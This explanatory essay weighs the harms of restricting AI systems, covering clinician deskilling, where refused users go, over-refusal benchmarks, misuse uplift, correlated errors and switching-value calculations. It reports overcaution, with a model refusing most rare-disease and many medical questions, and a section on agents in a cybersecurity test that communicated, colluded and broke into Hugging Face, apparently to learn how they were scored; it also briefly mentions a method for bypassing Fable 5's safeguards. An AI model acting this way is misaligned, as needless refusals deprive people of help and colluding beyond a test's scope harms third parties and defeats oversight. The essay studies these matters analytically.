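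But the patients in the two periods may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the tool to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. They couldn't adjust for how long doctors spent looking, because they had no record of it.

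These doctors' adenoma detection rate was also lower with the AI on (25.3 per cent) than before it arrived (28.4 per cent), although a pooled analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors who were used to it did worse when it was off. The difference could also be chance.

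*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a contested signal and notes that detection of advanced adenomas did not significantly decline. This is some evidence against a serious loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, because a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths before large ones.

A Norwegian trial came closer to a real ban. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

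| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may last only while doctors still use AI for other patients, as they did in Poland.

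The trial is too small to settle this. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study, by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the tool arrived, but those doctors may also have improved with practice.

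### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors had trained long before they used AI. People who start with AI may never develop the same skills, and experiments on short tasks give this worry some support. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 problems of increasing difficulty, some with an AI assistant and some alone, and then everyone worked on three more without it. Those who had used the assistant did better on the first 12, but they solved fewer of the last three and gave up on more of them than those who had worked alone throughout.

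*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured people's speed at logic puzzles before and after a practice session. All three groups improved on average. People with cheap access to AI help gained 1.32 correct answers a minute, those who had to pay more for help gained 1.66, and those with no help gained 1.95. The difference between the cheap-help and no-help groups could easily be chance. If it is real, it means that people with cheap help missed out on practice, not that they lost skill they already had.

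The design of the tool probably matters too, because users may learn a movement that a system demonstrates but have nothing to practise if it supplies the answers. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching a kidney wound while an AI system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group in later tests without the guidance.

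A benefits office that has used a model for ten years could have both experienced caseworkers, who may need only a few weeks to recover old habits, and newer ones, who may have to learn to pick out doubtful claims for the first time. The office could test this before any ban by having both groups screen a small random sample of claims without the model. The results would understate how well they might do after months of practice, so the office would need to repeat the test after the ban, once the caseworkers had settled into the work.

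## Restricting general-purpose AI models

When a benefits office loses its screening model, managers decide who takes over the claims. Nobody makes that decision for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and carries out tasks for millions of people. If a restriction stops a chatbot from discussing a woman's chest pain, she may phone a doctor, search the web, ask her sister, try another model or do nothing.

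### Where refused users go

A regulator or developer can estimate the effect of a refusal in four steps:

1. Define which requests it stops and who makes them. A rule against discussing drug doses affects nurses and worried parents as well as people planning to harm themselves.
2. Estimate what share of these people take each path afterwards. A developer can survey users after a refusal or, if the requests are low-risk, refuse a random half of them and follow up both halves. A regulator can study earlier bans.
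3. Estimate the harm along each path, for the kind of people who take it.
4. Multiply each share by its harm, add up the results, and subtract the harm that would have occurred if the model had answered.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and it refuses to answer. The harm is a delay in getting urgent care.

| After the refusal | People | Share delayed | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
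| Doctor or nurse | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Search engine | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Another model | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Friend or relative | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Nobody | 50 | 12% | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 44 |

If the original model's answers would have led to delays for 40 people (4 per cent), the refusal adds four delays. If 200 of the people who searched the web had seen a doctor instead, there would be 36 delays after the refusal, so it would prevent four. If the model were compared with doctors alone, the refusal would appear to prevent 30.

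An option can also become more or less harmful as more people use it. People who see a doctor quickly may have milder illnesses or better insurance than others, and sending more patients to the same doctors could make everyone wait longer.

### Clinicians with and without a model

The best evidence on what clinicians would lose comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients there without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes as they type and flags possible mistakes.

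*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial that gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so removing the tool might do some harm or none.

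The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' work. Reviewers who read 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with it.

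Better diagnoses may have little effect on failures within 14 days, because most patients recover anyway and some illnesses cause harm slowly. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Missing it could have harmed the child years later without affecting the trial's main result.

Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about 20 per cent. The experts considered officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. A ban would therefore remove the benefit officers now get from the tool, which is less than it could provide if they used it better.

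The trial used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. A current model might help more, especially in clinics with less support. Penda also used simple automated reminders before it had a language model, so under a ban it might return to those rather than leave officers with no help.

### Patients asking for themselves

Patients have less medical knowledge to check a model's answer against. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios. Some people used one of three language models, and the others used whatever sources they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than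 the group without them.

In these scenarios, then, people would have lost little if the models had been taken away, provided they looked for information elsewhere. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the details that people leave out. The experiment also provides little evidence about patients who would have done nothing without a model.

### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

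Illinois restricted AI therapy services in August 2025 through the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. Silverboard and Santana (2025) describe the Act in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* as partly a response to news stories about chatbots that gave inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, levon003 (2025) points out that the Act exempts peer support and religious counselling.

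Illinois' law stops companies from offering AI as therapy but doesn't stop people from telling a general chatbot about their depression, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*. The article also mentions a national shortage of professional therapy, which makes it doubtful that everyone who loses an AI service will see a therapist. But the shortage doesn't show how long a new patient waits in Chicago or a rural county.

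There seem to be no published estimates of how many people lost a service because of the Illinois law, what they turned to instead, or whether fewer came to harm. Researchers could survey former users of therapy apps, and compare waiting times and calls to crisis lines in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. If 10 per cent of an app's users found a therapist and 60 per cent switched to a general chatbot, the law's effect on them would depend mostly on whether the app or the chatbot gave safer advice.

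### Counting needless refusals

Developers measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two common tests, a 962-prompt selection from OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. Many of the prompts sound sensitive but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A second model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count as over-refusal.

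A low refusal rate is only desirable if the model still refuses dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology, therefore adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. Each prompt is given five times, so a model can answer at most three of the 75. Improving one measure can worsen the other. Anthropic found that, in one set of cybersecurity tests, its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor did, but also refused more harmless ones.

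These tests don't measure what users do after a refusal. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate how much that omission matters. Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, refused 17.4 per cent of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and answered 96.6 per cent of the rest correctly. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none.

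If users gave up whenever Fable 5 refused a question, they would get correct answers to 79.7 per cent of the questions. If they took the refused questions to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, the figure would be about 96 per cent, assuming that Opus 4.8 did as well on those questions as on the whole exam. That assumption is plausible, because all three of the other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

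Refusals were a bigger problem for rare diseases. Given lists of patients' symptoms, Fable 5 refused 99.4 per cent of 1,122 cases, and more neutral wording got it to answer fewer than a tenth of those. Opus 4.8 refused none and included the right disease among its ten suggestions 57 per cent of the time. A doctor could switch to Opus 4.8 and lose little, but without access to another model would lose a useful list of possible diagnoses.

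A developer can also choose the replacement process. Anthropic's documentation describes passing blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in 1,945 refusals, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester saw it on about 8 per cent of tasks. So the same block could give one user a slightly weaker answer and another no answer.

Such high refusal rates are unusual. In *HealMed* (2026), the highest refusal rate among four models from other developers was 0.44 per cent of open-ended medical questions across nine languages. The model with that rate refused 2 per cent in Zulu and none in English, so speakers of some languages may need an alternative more often.

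### The baseline for misuse

Refusals also protect the public from people who want help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. A *misuse assessment* compares what such a person could do using a model to what they could do using existing tools, such as search engines and older models. The difference is often called *uplift*. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using existing tools, and 10 succeed. If 13 of another 100 succeed with the new model's help, the uplift is three successes, even though the model helped all 13.

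This comparison measures the danger a model adds, while the health comparison measures the help people lose without it. Judging a refusal rule requires both, with separate estimates of what honest and malicious users do after a refusal. An honest user may give up after one refusal, while a determined thief tries five other models. In that case, the rule deprives honest users of a lot of help and barely slows the thief.

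It also matters which existing tools a model is compared with. If the success rate starts at 10 per cent and each of ten successive models adds three percentage points, each model looks nearly harmless on its own, but together they raise the rate to 40 per cent. Comparing a model with its latest rivals makes sense for a regulator who can withdraw only that model, because the rivals will remain available. A regulator who can restrict all of them should consider the whole increase.

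### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. According to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026), the department had lifted the controls by 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

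Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that a demonstration of the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. If so, Fable 5 gave users no added capability in those cases, and withdrawing it prevented little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the demonstration may not have shown everything the method could do. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders have little basis for judging the danger.

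More is known about what programmers did once Fable 5 was withdrawn. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 for work they published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the model's first three days, 82 per cent of the code changes they proposed with Claude's help named Fable 5. During the withdrawal, 75 per cent named Opus 4.8. These records wouldn't show switches to other companies' models.

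Compared with developers who never used Fable 5, this group had a slightly larger share of its changes accepted within a week when the model was available. The difference was 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Counting changes made with or without Claude, the group did not slow down during the withdrawal, proposing 5.0 a day each compared with 4.8 before the release.

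These figures could still miss a real loss. More than 90 per cent of changes had been accepted before Fable 5 arrived, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had accepted 95 per cent of the changes themselves. A better model could therefore raise the rate only slightly, and the rate doesn't measure whether the code was better or took less effort. Three days was also a short time to learn what the model could do.

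*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week Fable 5 was released to 17.6 per cent in late June, while the share of GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 per cent. But four days after the order, Z.ai released a model much cheaper than Fable 5, which could have drawn users even without the order. Anthropic's total traffic was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

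Any users who did move to GLM were beyond the order's reach. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that people can download such models and run them on their own computers, where neither governments nor developers can easily cut off access. Attackers can do this too.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

An earlier ban removed a whole chatbot rather than just its newest version. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Two teams, again using GitHub data, compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries.

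Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied programmers over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two days, while experienced ones did slightly worse on routine tasks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper based on fewer users, had reported that output halved for two days, but the later findings replace that result.

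*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent. It also found that beginners gained the most from having ChatGPT, which seems to contradict the other study. The different periods may explain this. ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in 2023, so beginners without it could have saved time at first by not having to fix that code, then fallen behind on problems they couldn't solve alone. Neither study establishes that this happened.

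Both results are averages over programmers who used ChatGPT and those who didn't. If a third had used it, a 6.4 per cent fall overall would mean a fall of about 19 per cent among users. Some users may also have evaded the ban, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available. A ban on all AI coding help could therefore have caused a larger fall.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some harms have no useful human comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

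Human security testers sometimes break rules too. But if each of 1,200 testers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining a break-in, only about one would join on average. Copies of a model share weaknesses, which can lead to *correlated error*, the same mistake repeated across many cases because one system handles them all. These agents could also influence one another. How often individual people misbehave is therefore a poor guide to the danger of running hundreds of agents together.

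OpenAI could compare ways of running the test, such as using fewer agents, isolating them better or requiring a person to approve risky actions. For each, it would need to estimate the chance of another break-in and how much it would still learn about the model. Cancelling the test would prevent this kind of accident, but the company might then release a model without knowing that it could break into other companies' computers.

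## Weighing the harms on one scale

A restriction on AI usually trades one kind of harm for another. It may lead an office to refuse more valid claims, pay fewer invalid ones, keep people waiting and avoid a small chance of a large accident. Expressing these effects in one unit shows which disputed number would change the verdict, though it can't settle what each effect is worth.

### The calculation

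Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 7,000 are valid. It wrongly denies 400 claims and wrongly grants 600. A proposed law would give the decisions to caseworkers, who would wrongly deny 700 and wrongly grant 500.

The AI makes 1,000 errors and the caseworkers 1,200, but comparing these totals makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. An *error-cost ratio* is the number of errors of one kind that are as bad as one error of the other kind. If a wrong denial is *c* times as bad as a wrong grant, the AI's errors do as much harm as 400*c* + 600 wrong grants, and the caseworkers' errors as much as 700*c* + 500. The restriction prevents 100 wrong grants but causes 300 wrong denials, so it reduces harm only if 300*c* is less than 100, or *c* is below one third.

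The next step is to add what the error counts leave out. Appeals might correct 10 per cent of the AI's wrong denials and 30 per cent of the caseworkers', perhaps because caseworkers give reasons that a claimant can dispute. Caseworkers may also cost more, take longer or leave some claims undecided. The table shows one change at a time.

| | Harm with the AI | Harm with caseworkers | Restriction reduces harm if *c* is below |
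|---|---|---|---|
| Errors alone | 400*c* + 600 | 700*c* + 500 | 0.33 |
| Appeals correct some denials | 360*c* + 600 | 490*c* + 500 | 0.77 |
| Caseworkers cost £5 more per claim | 400*c* + 600 | 700*c* + 550 | 0.17 |
| Caseworkers take a month longer | 400*c* + 600 | 826*c* + 500 | 0.23 |
| Caseworkers leave 1,000 claims undecided | 400*c* + 600 | 980*c* + 450 | 0.26 |

The last three rows need more invented values. A wrong grant costs £1,000, so spending an extra £5 on every claim costs as much as 50 wrong grants. For each of the 6,300 valid claims that caseworkers grant, a month's delay is one-fiftieth as bad as a wrong denial. In the last row, caseworkers decide 9,000 claims at their usual error rates, and leaving a valid claim undecided is half as bad as denying it.

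The restriction's only benefit here is 100 fewer wrong grants, worth £100,000. So if caseworkers cost over £10 more per claim, no value of *c* can justify the restriction, given the first row's error counts.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, calls a threshold like these a *switching value*, the point at which an option stops being value for money. Another example is 5.4 per cent, the share of families who would have to drive instead of fly before a rule on infant seats did net harm. The guide says officials should calculate switching values for at least their preferred option.

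The office should also test whether the differences in error counts could be due to chance. If it audited 1,000 of the AI's decisions and 1,000 of the caseworkers', it would expect to find 40 wrong denials by the AI and 70 by the caseworkers, a gap that chance would rarely produce. It would also expect 60 wrong grants by the AI and 50 by the caseworkers, but chance would often produce a gap that small. The audit would therefore give much firmer evidence of the restriction's harm (more wrong denials) than of its benefit (fewer wrong grants).

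### Choosing the error-cost ratio

The right value of *c* depends on how much each error matters, which no audit can determine. Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2023) ran large experiments in the United States and Norway on the choice between giving some people more than they deserve and giving others less. Most participants worried more about giving too little, though views differed between the countries and across the political spectrum. An office that agreed with the majority would presumably set *c* above 1, where the restriction does net harm in every row of the table. A minister who worried mainly about fraud might choose 0.2, where the restriction reduces harm in four of the five rows.

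Income offers another basis for the ratio. HM Treasury gives a formula for weighting money by who gains or loses it:

welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

If claimants' median income is half the national figure, £1 counts about 2.5 times as much for them as for a typical household. But this weighting also implies that wrongly paying a poor family does good, since the money is worth more to them than to the average taxpayer. An office that thinks wrong grants are harmful has to justify that view on other grounds, such as unfairness to people who follow the rules.

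Analysts can also let readers apply their own values. The Dane County bail researchers did this by reporting the ratio, 1.78, above which their evidence favoured the judge over the algorithm.

### One fault, thousands of errors

In the case without appeals, with *c* set at 1, the AI causes 1,000 units of harm a year and the caseworkers cause 1,200. If there is also a yearly probability *p* that a fault in the AI, such as a broken data feed, wrongly denies 5,000 more claims before anyone notices, the AI's expected harm rises to 1,000 + 5,000*p*. The restriction then reduces expected harm when *p* exceeds 4 per cent.

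If the fault has exactly a 4 per cent chance of occurring each year, both processes average 1,200 errors a year, but the AI makes 1,000 in each of 24 years out of 25 and 6,000 in the other. The 5,000 extra denials in the bad year are correlated errors, since one fault causes them all. If caseworkers made their mistakes independently, their wrong denials would stay between about 650 and 750 a year in 19 years out of 20.

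A bad year may do more harm than its total suggests. A tribunal that can hear 1,000 appeals a year would need more than five years to hear 5,400, and some families would wait that long. But a single fault can be easier to repair than scattered mistakes, because once the office finds the broken feed, it can search for every affected claim. If it quickly corrected 80 per cent of the fault's denials, *p* would have to exceed 20 per cent to justify the restriction.

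Something similar happened in Britain, though with data matching rather than AI. In August 2025, the tax authority, HMRC, expanded a scheme it had piloted in 2024, which suspended child benefit when flight records suggested that a claimant had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the records included people who had cancelled their trips and missed people who flew out and came home by ferry. Officials had also dropped an initial check of payroll records, which could have shown that a claimant was still working in the UK. By the time the problems became clear in mid-October, HMRC had suspended payments to thousands of eligible claimants. It then brought back a simpler payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

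People can cause correlated errors too, for instance by putting a wrong instruction in every caseworker's manual. If caseworkers have a yearly chance *q* of a collective mistake of the same size, the restriction reduces harm only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than four percentage points.

### Checking one model with another

The office could have a second model check every denial, but this helps only if the two models fail on different claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both fail:

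share both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is zero, and models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent fail together on 0.5 per cent of cases. If the worse model makes every mistake that the better one makes, they fail together on 5 per cent.

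In the worked example, the AI wrongly denies 5.7 per cent of valid claims. Suppose a second model has the same error rate, and the office denies a claim only when both models would. This leaves 23 wrong denials if the models' errors are unrelated, but 181 if the errors have a correlation of 0.42. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested how well models judge other models' answers, found that average correlation between leading models from different companies. The correlation between Google's Gemini models was 0.40, so using a second model from another company made little difference.

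Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. At that correlation, even a checker that wrongly denied 15 per cent of valid claims would leave only about 100 wrong denials. A weaker model can therefore be the better check if it makes different mistakes. Any such check also lets through more invalid claims, because either model can grant one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' errors were also strongly correlated, but those of Claude and Gemini were nearly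 unrelated.

An office should therefore test the pair it plans to use, and measure how often both models make the same mistake as well as the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one method of reading models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Adding more models may not help with the hardest cases either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than expected from the correlations between pairs.

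It is less clear how these figures compare with people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But part of the 0.77 could come from how Spiro measured error, since two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison would be more convincing if Spiro had measured people's errors on the same questions in the same way.

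### Rejected everywhere

Shared decisions also change who bears the harm. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. If they all use the same model, half are, though the total number of rejections is the same. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the actual share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' decisions were unrelated, which gives 4 in this example. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that real systems all failed on the same case more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

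Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent for all four. If the decisions had been unrelated, the average rejection rate of 42 per cent would have led to about 3 per cent being rejected for all four. Even among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent for all ten.

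Some of this agreement may be justified, because weak applicants should fail more often than strong ones. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment that sent invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found the pattern of rejections they would expect if each company had decided independently. But the experiment's designers had made the applicants about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Human recruiters might agree more about real applicants.

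Better models can make the problem worse. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models in simulated hiring before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The models became less likely to choose older people, and the share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

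Kim and colleagues mention an argument that shared models can still benefit applicants on average. Employers hire about as many people either way, and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best, but this doesn't help applicants with no offers.

A benefits claimant can apply to only one office, but can often apply again. Suppose everyone refused in the worked example applies once more. The AI would give the same answers. If a second caseworker judged each claim independently of the first, wrong denials would fall from 700 to 70, while wrong grants would rise from 500 to about 917. The restriction would then reduce harm when *c* is above 0.96, which reverses the original verdict. Real caseworkers reading the same file would agree more often than this, but their inconsistency still gives wrongly refused claimants a second chance.

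### More decisions, more errors

AI decisions are often cheap, so an office may make more of them. The AI in the example errs on 10 per cent of claims and the caseworkers on 12 per cent. If the office can afford caseworkers for 10,000 claims but can run the AI on 20,000, the AI would make 2,000 errors and the caseworkers 1,200. The AI's total exceeds theirs once it decides more than 12,000 claims.

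Whether that is worse depends on what would otherwise happen to the extra cases. If 10,000 more applicants get an answer instead of waiting a year, the 1,000 wrong answers come with 9,000 right ones. But if the office uses the AI to investigate more people, each mistake burdens someone the office would otherwise have left alone.

HMRC's travel checks were at first more accurate than its other child benefit checks. In the 2024 pilot, 61 per cent of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50 per cent for the other checks. Over ten months, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, of whom 1,411 proved eligible. In the 2025 rollout, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in about three months, of whom 14,156 proved eligible or passed the later payroll check. Even at the pilot's error rate, a rollout this large would have stopped payments to about 9,200 eligible claimants. The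 number of eligible claimants affected may be somewhat below 14,156, because HMRC had begun letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

The rollout also saved an estimated £60 million before running costs, or about £4,200 for each eligible claimant suspended. The average family receives about £1,900 a year in child benefit, so a three-month suspension withheld less than £500, which HMRC later repaid. The distress would have to be worth several times the withheld money for the rollout to be worse than no checks at all. But running even the simple payroll check first would have been better, because it would have spared 5,327 claimants a suspension.

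### Severe harms with unknown probabilities

The calculation is much harder when nobody knows *p*. Ten years without a fault would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 26 per cent. The office would need 74 fault-free years to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 4 per cent. Watching 74 offices for one year would be a poor substitute if they all ran the same software, because they would share its faults.

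Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are near the bottom of that range.

Common ways of summarising risk can also hide a rare disaster. Analysts sometimes report a P90, the value that 90 per cent of outcomes fall below, but HM Treasury warns that it often misses extreme risks. If the chance of a fault is 4 per cent, the AI's P90 is 1,000 errors, the same as if the fault were impossible.

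In the benefits office, the harm has a limit. Even a fault that denied every valid claim would justify the restriction only if it had more than about a 3 per cent chance of happening each year. For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, or for agents that can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the worst case could be far larger. If an accident were as bad as 10 million wrong grants, a yearly chance of one in 50,000 would cancel an advantage of 200 fewer errors a year. Experience can't distinguish a chance of one in 50,000 from one in 500,000, so it can't settle whether the restriction is justified.

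Supporters of precaution would make the developer show that such an accident is very unlikely before anyone uses the system. Their case is strongest when the harm is permanent, because a regulator can lift a needless restriction but can't reverse a death. Developers may also be too optimistic. HM Treasury tells officials to adjust their forecasts for the errors in past ones, and a regulator could do the same with a developer's test results. If earlier systems had made 50 per cent more wrong denials in use than in testing, the regulator would raise its estimate of the AI's wrong denials from 400 to 600. The restriction would then reduce harm whenever *c* was below 1.

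But precaution also harms people. In the worked example with no fault, the restriction causes 300 extra wrong denials a year, and some of the families denied may lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake. A regulator who required proof of safety before every risky change would also have to forbid the switch to caseworkers.

### The cost of waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the best-known estimate of how many deaths delay can cause. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths in 500 scenarios. In one, people can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and the cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, early introduction saves 1.1 million lives and late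 introduction saves 580,000. Introducing the cars early saves more lives in the long run in every scenario.

The size of the gap depends on how much faster cars improve when many people use them. In these two scenarios, the early cars are nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale. If simulations and small test fleets could make cars that safe by 2025, far fewer people would die because of the wait. RAND says the model doesn't predict how quickly cars will improve or spread, because its users supply those figures.

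Public reaction could also change the result. A crash might provoke a backlash that halted the industry, and Kalra thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the study.

The argument about learning applies to other AI systems only if someone studies their mistakes. A benefits office that never rechecks denied claims will learn little from using a model for ten years. Restricting that model could still make some of the office's decisions worse, but it wouldn't slow the model's improvement much.

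### Small steps that can be reversed

Regulators have options other than full use and a ban. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of the fault is either 1 per cent or 20 per cent, and can't say which is more likely. The AI would make either 1,050 or 2,000 errors a year on average. The midpoint is 1,525, so an office that had to choose one permanently would prefer the caseworkers, who make 1,200.

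The office could instead let the AI decide a tenth of the claims for a year, while engineers deliberately broke data feeds in a copy of the system to see whether staff noticed. The trial would add about 33 expected errors. If it revealed the true chance of a fault, the office could use the AI if the chance was 1 per cent and caseworkers if it was 20 per cent. Expected errors would then fall from 1,200 a year to 1,125, which would make up for the trial's extra errors in less than six months.

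This is a simple form of *real options analysis*, which HM Treasury considers useful for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. The Treasury also warns that guessed probabilities can make the results look more precise than they are. A step is reversible only if the office keeps the means to reverse it. An office that dismisses its caseworkers after one good year with the AI can't easily return to them when a fault appears.

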